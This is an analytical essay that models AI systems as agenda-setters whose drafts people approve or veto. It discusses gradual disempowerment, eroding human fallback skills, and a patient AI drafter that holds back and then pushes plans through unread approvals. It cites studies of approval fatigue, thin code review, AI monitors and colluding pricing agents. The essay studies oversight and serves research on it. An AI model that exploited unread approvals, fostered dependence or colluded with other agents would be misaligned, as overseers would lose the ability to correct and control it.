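The veto holder is whoever must approve the draft, if approval is required. Codex, a coding agent, has settings called "Ask for approval," "Approve for me" and "Full Access," and *AuthorityLens* (2026) notes that the structure of authority can differ fundamentally between them. The setter model fits "Ask for approval," but under "Full Access" there may be no veto.

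### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that the setter's aims are stable. In Park's experiments, training that aligned an AI model with its vendor's values made its recommendations harder to change. But *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) cites research showing that language models tend to agree with views their users state, even mistaken ones. A system like that would draft 40 once the council said it wanted 40. The setter's advantage would disappear, but if 40 was a bad idea, the council might never learn that.

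The setter must also know what will pass. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a language model act as a committee of three in which any member could block a plan. The proposer saw everyone's payoffs and a reminder that it needed all three votes, yet 54 of its 60 proposals failed, all of which would have left another member worse off. Showing it how many members each plan would benefit cut the failures to 29, so this weakness may not last. A system that sees thousands of approval decisions could also learn what people will accept.

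A third assumption is that the setter makes one final offer, but the council can ask an AI system for another draft in seconds. As in Primo's model, asking again doesn't help if the system already knows the council's limit and never goes below it. If the system has to guess the limit, the council may get a better plan by refusing the first. But a contractor could instruct the system never to revise a plan, a commitment that a legislature would find hard to make.

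Finally, the council may be unable to judge the plan. *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a general theory of proposals, shows why this matters more when the drafter has many options. In its main example, an option is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x is random and averages 1. About 86% of options benefit both. The proposer sees K options and submits one. If the responder can never evaluate it, the proposer submits the option with the highest x, which on average is

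1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

This is 1.83 for three options and 2.08 for four. With four or more, a responder who approves everything loses on average (0.72 with eight options), so it should refuse everything, even though most options would have helped both sides. An AI system that can generate hundreds of plans and submit the one that best serves its aims would be an extreme case of such a proposer.

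Proposals improve when the responder might be able to evaluate them, but the responder still doesn't fully trust them. If there are eight options and the responder can evaluate a proposal one time in four, the proposer submits something good for both sides about 84% of the time. Yet only 34% of proposals pass, because a responder who can't evaluate a proposal still has reason to suspect it. Both sides would do better if someone drew one of the eight options at random.

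### When doing without the drafts gets worse

The main prediction is that the system can move spending further from what the council wants as the status quo gets worse for the council. If the council relies on the system for years, its planners may leave or lose practice. If they can then manage only 10 without the system, the council will accept anything up to 70, so the system can move spending from 45 to 70. If they can manage nothing, the system can get 80. The council's loss rises from 5 to 30 and then to 40, although its preferences, its right to refuse and the system's aims have not changed.

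Several recent models describe how the fallback could decline. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person's skill and reliance on AI change together. Depending on where they start, the person either keeps learning or settles into lasting delegation and loses skill. With a more capable AI system, a wider range of starting points leads to lasting delegation, even as the system's help appears beneficial for longer. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that skill erosion can lock a whole population into widespread use of AI.

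An employer can slow the decline by keeping people involved in the work, but *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that this lowers current output if those people do the work less well than the AI system. The council faces the same trade-off. As long as the system's plans are good, planners whose work the council doesn't use look like an unnecessary expense.

These models explain why q might fall. Romer and Rosenthal's model explains why a drafter would benefit, and it also implies that a patient drafter may hold back at first. Suppose the council would dismiss its planners only after three years of plans for exactly 40. By proposing 40 instead of 45, the system gives up 5 a year for three years. After that it can get 80 instead of 45, a gain of 35 a year. If the arrangement continues indefinitely, the system gains overall whenever its discount factor is above one half. The planners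 might also leave without any such strategy, while the system takes 45 every year.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, found a similar threshold for an AI adviser that can't act on its own. People are free to ignore its advice in any one exchange, but each exchange can make them more likely to follow the next. If ε is the share of behavior that follows the advice, then

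next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades, not the discount factor. An adviser rewarded for approval gains by building reliance if it is patient enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes this incentive but does not reverse changes the adviser has already made.

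In the council example, ε could be the chance that the council approves a plan without reading it. Suppose that if the council refuses a plan, it gets the 10 its planners can manage. A plan for 70 is certain to pass and leaves the system 30 from its ideal. A plan for 100 passes only if nobody reads it, so the system's expected distance is 90(1 − ε). The system therefore does better by proposing 100 once ε exceeds two thirds. If reliance starts at zero, never fades and grows with η = 0.1, it exceeds two thirds after 11 plans. A plan for 100 that passes leaves the council 60 from its ideal, twice as far as if it had refused.

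Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. Using AI could also improve the fallback, since q might rise if refusing one system means switching to another with different aims. The prediction therefore applies to people who come to depend on one source of drafts, or on several with similar aims.

### When refusing is costly

Refusal may also cost time, effort or goodwill. If it costs the council k, in the same units as policy, the council accepts any plan x for which

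|x − v| ≤ |q − v| + k

This widens the acceptance set by k at each end. When q < v < s, the outcome is the smaller of s and 2v − q + k.

| What the staff can manage (q) | Outcome if refusing is free | Outcome if refusing costs 10 | Outcome if refusing costs 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 45 | 55 | 75 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

When q is 10 and refusing lowers the council's payoff by 10, the council ends up 40 from its ideal, although its own staff's plan would have been 30 away. A veto guarantees the status-quo payoff only if using it doesn't reduce the council's payoff. The same arithmetic applies when a school board threatens to close a bus route, except that no one has to make a threat here.

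Even a small cost of refusing can lead to a large total increase in spending when each approved plan becomes the next status quo. Suppose spending is 60. If vetoing is free, the council refuses every increase. If refusing costs 10 and the council judges each plan separately, it will accept 70, then 80, then 90 and finally 100. A council that looked ahead might refuse the first increase, but it would pay 10 again each time it refused another plan from the system.

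Niu finds a historical parallel in Ming China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for the throne. No emperor could handle every petition, so secretaries attached slips with proposed replies, which the emperor could approve or replace. Niu argues that the draft effectively became the decision, because approving it took a stroke of the brush and rejecting it meant working out a new answer. Niu quotes a complaint in one history that emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Such approval doesn't show whose wishes prevailed, since secretaries who knew their emperor well would have drafted what he wanted.

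Fear of blame can also discourage officials from overriding an AI system. Niu notes that officials who override it and turn out to be wrong bear full responsibility, while those who follow it can point to its usual reliability. Careful review also takes time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that when general-purpose AI takes over analysis, an organization can get the promised savings only by relaxing human oversight. A council that checked every plan as thoroughly as if it were writing one would lose much of the time the system was meant to save.

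### Predictions that can be tested

As with presidential vetoes, a low refusal rate is not evidence of who controls the outcome. The council approves every plan from a well-informed system, whether that system wants 45 or 100. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on everyday use of language models, likewise argues that deferring to AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. A high refusal rate does not prove that people are in control, since the responder in the cherry-picking example refuses many proposals that would have helped it.

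In a better test, researchers would ask people what they want before showing them a draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order as a guard against rubber-stamping, and the answers would also provide an estimate of v. Researchers could then randomly make refusal harder for some people than for others. If the drafter adjusts to what people will accept, making refusal harder should move approved drafts toward the drafter's aims while refusals remain rare. If the drafter doesn't adjust, the drafts should stay the same and people should refuse fewer of them.

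Adding more AI drafters with the same aims should make little difference, because rival drafters help the council only if they want conflicting outcomes. Likewise, an AI reviewer should help little if it shares the drafter's aims. *AuthorityLens* describes a bank where one party can only request payments and another can only approve them. If copies of one model fill both roles, the approving copy may catch random mistakes, but it has no reason to stop a payment that serves their shared aims.

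A right to propose or amend should change outcomes more than extra approval steps do. If three committees that all want 40 must approve the plan, the system still gets 70. A committee that wants 30 would reduce the outcome to 50, but it would also block the increase to 40 that the council wants if the planners could manage 35 again. If the council can instead amend the plan without any effort, it gets 40.

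The right to amend loses value as amending becomes harder. As in Jo's model of a boss who revises drafts, the system can push the outcome past 40 by as much as the burden of amending. If that burden is 5, the outcome is 45. If it is 30 or more, the council does no better than it would with only a veto. Making drafts easier to edit should therefore change outcomes even when adding another approval screen doesn't.

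*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) requires that the person giving approval be able to inspect the evidence, request further checks and genuinely override a recommendation. This would protect the council from approving a plan for 100 without reading it, but the system could still get 70 unless overriding includes writing an alternative.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

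Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. If AI systems replace the taxpayers, officials and soldiers that governments need, governments have less reason to respond to citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue. Politicians might still make the formal decisions while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

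The setter model supports only part of this argument. If people can veto freely and the status quo is fixed, their loss is limited, however extreme the drafter is. They can lose more only if the status quo gets worse, vetoing becomes burdensome, their own wishes change, or the system no longer requires their consent.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect all four. Organizations that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't, so refusing AI becomes a worse option even for an organization whose staff have kept their skills. AI work may become too fast and complex for people to check. AI-made culture may change what people want. And a government that no longer needs people's taxes or labor can ignore their objections. People then no longer have a veto, so the setter model no longer applies.

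*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) objects that the scenario of gradually losing control to AI includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People may organize, resist or reject AI long before they lose control. Evidence on vetoes partly supports this objection. Responders in ultimatum games refuse offers they resent, and Oregon's voters raised their status quo budget to keep schools from closing. But closed schools are easy to notice, whereas a council that approves a good plan every year may not notice that its staff could no longer write one. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would come in time or succeed.

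### If the drafter is well aligned

A common reply is that people have nothing to fear from a system that shares their goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the argument that highly capable AI would not disempower humanity if doing so conflicted with its own final goals. In the setter model, the reply is correct for a single proposal, because a system that wants 45, as the planners do, will propose 45 however little they can manage on their own.

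The answer is less reassuring if the system's aims can change. If a new contractor reconfigures it to favor 100, the council's loss depends on how far the fallback has worsened in the meantime, just as the voter's loss did when the friendly school board was replaced. The fallback seems unnecessary while the system is well aligned, so the council may give it up when it would be easiest to keep.

It also matters whose goals the system shares, since the contractor's system might be perfectly aligned with the contractor. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a few people who controlled a very powerful aligned system would gain an unparalleled concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because every system could do its assigned job while society drifted away from what people want.

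AI could also weaken existing setters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned systems could represent people in lawmaking they can't follow themselves, though it also argues that law must protect human participation from competitive pressure. In the earlier example of a school board and a taxpayers' group, the board could get 50 when it cost the group 20 to draft a rival budget. If AI reduced that cost to 2, the board could get only 41. The group would still need the right to put its budget to a vote and an AI system that drafted for it rather than for the board.

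## Evidence on how people approve or refuse what AI systems draft

Most of the evidence comes from software development, because programmers who use AI agents approve or refuse drafts all day and their tools record each answer. These records are good evidence of how carefully people use a veto. They are much weaker evidence of what the setter model predicts, which is how far the drafts are from what people want.

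### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission to run a command or present a plan of its work for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

A drafter that knows what will pass is rarely refused, whatever its aims, so the 97% approval rate is weak evidence about who is in control. Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading, although it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The 39% figure for plans would be odd if each plan were a well-judged final offer, but users can ask for another plan, and some of the rejections are probably requests for changes. To find out whether those rejections helped, one would have to compare the first plans with the ones that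 users finally accepted, and Anthropic gives only the rates.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad proposal. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue," though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

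In the city council example, the system did better by proposing 100 once the chance of unread approval exceeded two thirds. These testers let 86% of the dangerous commands through, which is above that threshold, but some may have read the command without seeing the danger. They were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own files could let considerably fewer through.

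Anthropic published these numbers to support a product change. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August the company replaced the prompts with that check as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Many users had already given up their veto. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

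The check is an AI system. However, its success doesn't test the prediction that an AI reviewer helps little if it shares the drafter's aims, because the planted commands were mistakes that neither the agent nor its user would want.

### Code that people merge

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*. Others can comment on it, ask for revisions, merge it into the code or close it without merging. This process is closer to an open rule than to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, although revising someone else's code takes work.

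People do turn down code from AI agents. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (November 2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that reviews pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. At any given moment, programmers were 21.5% less likely to merge a bot's pull request that Copilot had reviewed than a pull request in the comparison group, which had no Copilot review. The paper suggests that bots' contributions are worse on average or fit the projects less well. If so, the drafter often misjudges what will pass, whereas the simple setter model assumes that the drafter knows.

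Reviewers may also judge a change by who submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to the outcome, for both humans and agents. A reviewer who can't evaluate every change has reason to rely on those attributes.

Many pull requests get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review rather than from a general habit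 of accepting AI code without review. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had a review rate below 30%, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

The most detailed record comes from one software company, studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

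| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows an increase to 2.09 times the earlier level between early 2025 and April 2026, for the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The merge rate fell only a little, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (*reverts*) stayed flat or fell slightly.

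Steady rates like these are consistent with good drafts, but also with weak review. Suppose one draft in ten used to be bad, and reviewers read every draft and refused only the bad ones, so they merged 90%. Now suppose one in five of the agents' drafts is bad, and reviewers read only half of the drafts they receive. They refuse half of the bad drafts and still merge 90%, but one merged change in nine is now bad.

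Reverts should be more informative, since bad code that passes review has to be reverted, but only if someone notices it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written code soon afterward. Within two weeks of merging it, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

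The study supports the prediction that organizations get the full savings from AI only by relaxing oversight. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and approvals without comment roughly doubled. However, reviewers still took reviewing AI-written code seriously. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

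Evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, but those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. The faster merging may partly reflect easier tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

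Reviewing has become slow compared with drafting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the company's finding that agents there spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. In the model, users accept a wider range of drafts when refusing takes time or effort. An idle agent adds to that burden, because a user who refuses has to wait for the next draft and then read it. Neither figure measures how much worse a draft people accept as a result.

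### Text that people sign

Opinions are easier to compare with a draft than code is, because researchers can ask for them before the AI writes anything. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) did this with 1,501 British adults. They rated their agreement with three political propositions on a scale from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and expanded these into a paragraph. An AI model then received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which the participants had to edit until it reflected their opinion.

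People who had just written out their own reasons edited the model's version only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. The rate stayed below 30% for every kind of input, even when the model was given only the rating and had to generate all the reasons.

Participants evidently found most drafts close enough that editing them wasn't worth the effort, but the study doesn't show how far a draft could have strayed before they corrected it. They may have found the paragraphs accurate. The AI models were also meant to express each participant's view, so the experiment can't show what participants would have accepted from a drafter with different aims. It does suggest that a right to amend may protect people less than the agenda-setter model predicts if they rarely use it.

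Drafts can also change what people want. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) reports that experiments have begun to show that writing with an AI assistant can shift both the views people express and the opinions they hold afterward. Bhat interviewed 19 people about the experience and traced how ideas developed in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became central to the work and replaced some of the effort of coming up with ideas. The writers didn't notice the influence, and they felt fully in control because they could, in principle, always edit the text.

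The setter model treats the veto holder's ideal point as fixed, but a shift in that point moves the highest plan the veto holder will accept by twice as much. Suppose that working with the system moves the council's ideal from 40 to 45, while its own staff can still manage only 10. The highest plan the council will accept, 2v − q, rises from 70 to 80. A plan at 80 is 40 away from the council's original ideal, whereas refusing would have left it only 30 away. If asked afterward, the council would say that it wanted 45 and had no reason to regret its vote. Bhat's study supports the idea that such influence goes unnoticed, but it does not measure a shift of this kind in a policy decision.

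### Who chooses the subject

AI laboratories use agents more heavily than almost anyone, so they are a good place to look for a change in who decides what to work on. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies themselves.

METR, a research organization independent of Anthropic, spent 11 weeks studying how the company uses AI in its own research, and its assessment appeared in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that human researchers remain in control and that the gains come largely from using AI as a research assistant, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence,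 but readers have to take its word for much of it.

In September, Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, where the AI system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would also identify the problem and decide what work to do. Anthropic says it has not reached that level in any area it measured.

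In the 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude reportedly leads, people still choose the subject and Claude does most of the drafting. The European Council and the Commission divide their work in a similar way. Anthropic reported the figure itself and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up evaluating AI work.

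Anthropic's figures on supervision suggest that a person seldom looks at any single decision. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. The low blocking rate is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and a lenient monitor.

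In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

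These statements are also self-reported, and the planning figure counts words, which measure influence poorly. An agent can suggest the next experiment in one line and then write thousands of lines of code to run it. If researchers usually accepted the suggestion, the agent would set much of the agenda with a tiny share of its output. The frequent interventions are better evidence of human control because they show people changing the work rather than only approving it. But OpenAI does not say whether those people were correcting the agent's aims or helping it when it got stuck.

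### Laws, bargains and collusion

Legislatures have begun to vote on text that AI systems wrote. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-drafted ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman who introduced it, said he had submitted the text unchanged, and he revealed its source only after the vote.

A person chose the subject, and Rosário could have rewritten or discarded the draft. The case shows that an elected body can approve a complete AI draft, but it does not show that ChatGPT moved the law away from what the council wanted. Colleagues who believed Rosário had written the draft would have judged it by what they knew of him. A larger study could use Rauh's word count to compare an AI system's first draft with the final text, if the drafters kept the first draft. But an unchanged draft would be as hard to interpret as it was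 for EU laws.

The language model in Ali's bargaining experiment fell well short of a setter who knows exactly what will pass. It is also uncertain how far resentment would restrain an AI drafter. Sanfey's participants accepted low offers from a computer more readily than from a person, which suggests that an AI system could ask for more. But that computer had no aims and gave no reasons. People might resent an offer more if they knew a contractor had set up the system to profit from them, and less if the system gave them a persuasive explanation. The approval studies don't settle this, because the programmers had no money to share with the agent and couldn't see what it stood to gain.

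Rival drafters protect the veto holder only if they compete. In experiments that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024, pricing agents built on language models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices a lot. The agents seem to have been avoiding a price war, much like the colluding setters who divide $100.

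This is bad news for a city council that hopes to get better terms by asking several AI systems for bids year after year. It matters less for policy, where drafters who want opposite changes usually have little to gain from colluding. The experiments used models now several generations old, and newer ones might compete harder or collude better.

### An experiment that would measure the advantage

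None of this research measures the setter's advantage. Measuring it requires knowing what the person wants, what the drafter wants, what happens after a refusal, and what the outcome would have been if the person could also propose. The British writing study recorded the first of these, and the studies of code recorded none.

A laboratory experiment could fix the first three. As in Lupia's elections, researchers would pay participants according to how close the outcome came to an assigned ideal point, such as 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. They would instruct an AI system to get the outcome as close to 100 as it could and let it learn from earlier participants' decisions. They would randomly assign whether refusing the draft led to an outcome of 35 or 10, whether refusing carried a cost, and whether the participant could rewrite the draft. The model makes a definite prediction for each case.

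| Result of a refusal | Approve or refuse only | Approve or refuse, and refusing costs 10 | Free to amend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 40 |

The setter's advantage is the difference between the first and last columns of outcomes, so it should be 5 in the upper row and 30 in the lower one. If the prediction fails, the outcomes could suggest why. Suppose a refusal leads to an outcome of 10 and carries no penalty. If the system doesn't adjust to what people accept and keeps proposing 100, careful participants will refuse and end up at 10, while those who approve without reading will end up at 100. Approved proposals well below 70 would suggest that the system drafts cautiously or that participants reject offers they resent.

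When participants' pay depends on an assigned ideal point, drafts can't persuade them to prefer a different one. To detect the kind of influence that Bhat describes, researchers would need a second version of the experiment that uses participants' own opinions, such as how much a town should spend on its roads. They would ask each participant for a figure before the first draft and after the last, then compare the change with that in a group that saw no drafts.

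Companies that sell coding agents could run a similar test on real work. They could ask a random sample of users to describe the change they want before the agent presents its plan, then let half of them edit the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The result of a refusal would be hardest to observe, because someone would have to do the job without the agent. Employers could measure this by randomly choosing a few tasks each month for people to do without the agent, which would also keep those people in practice.
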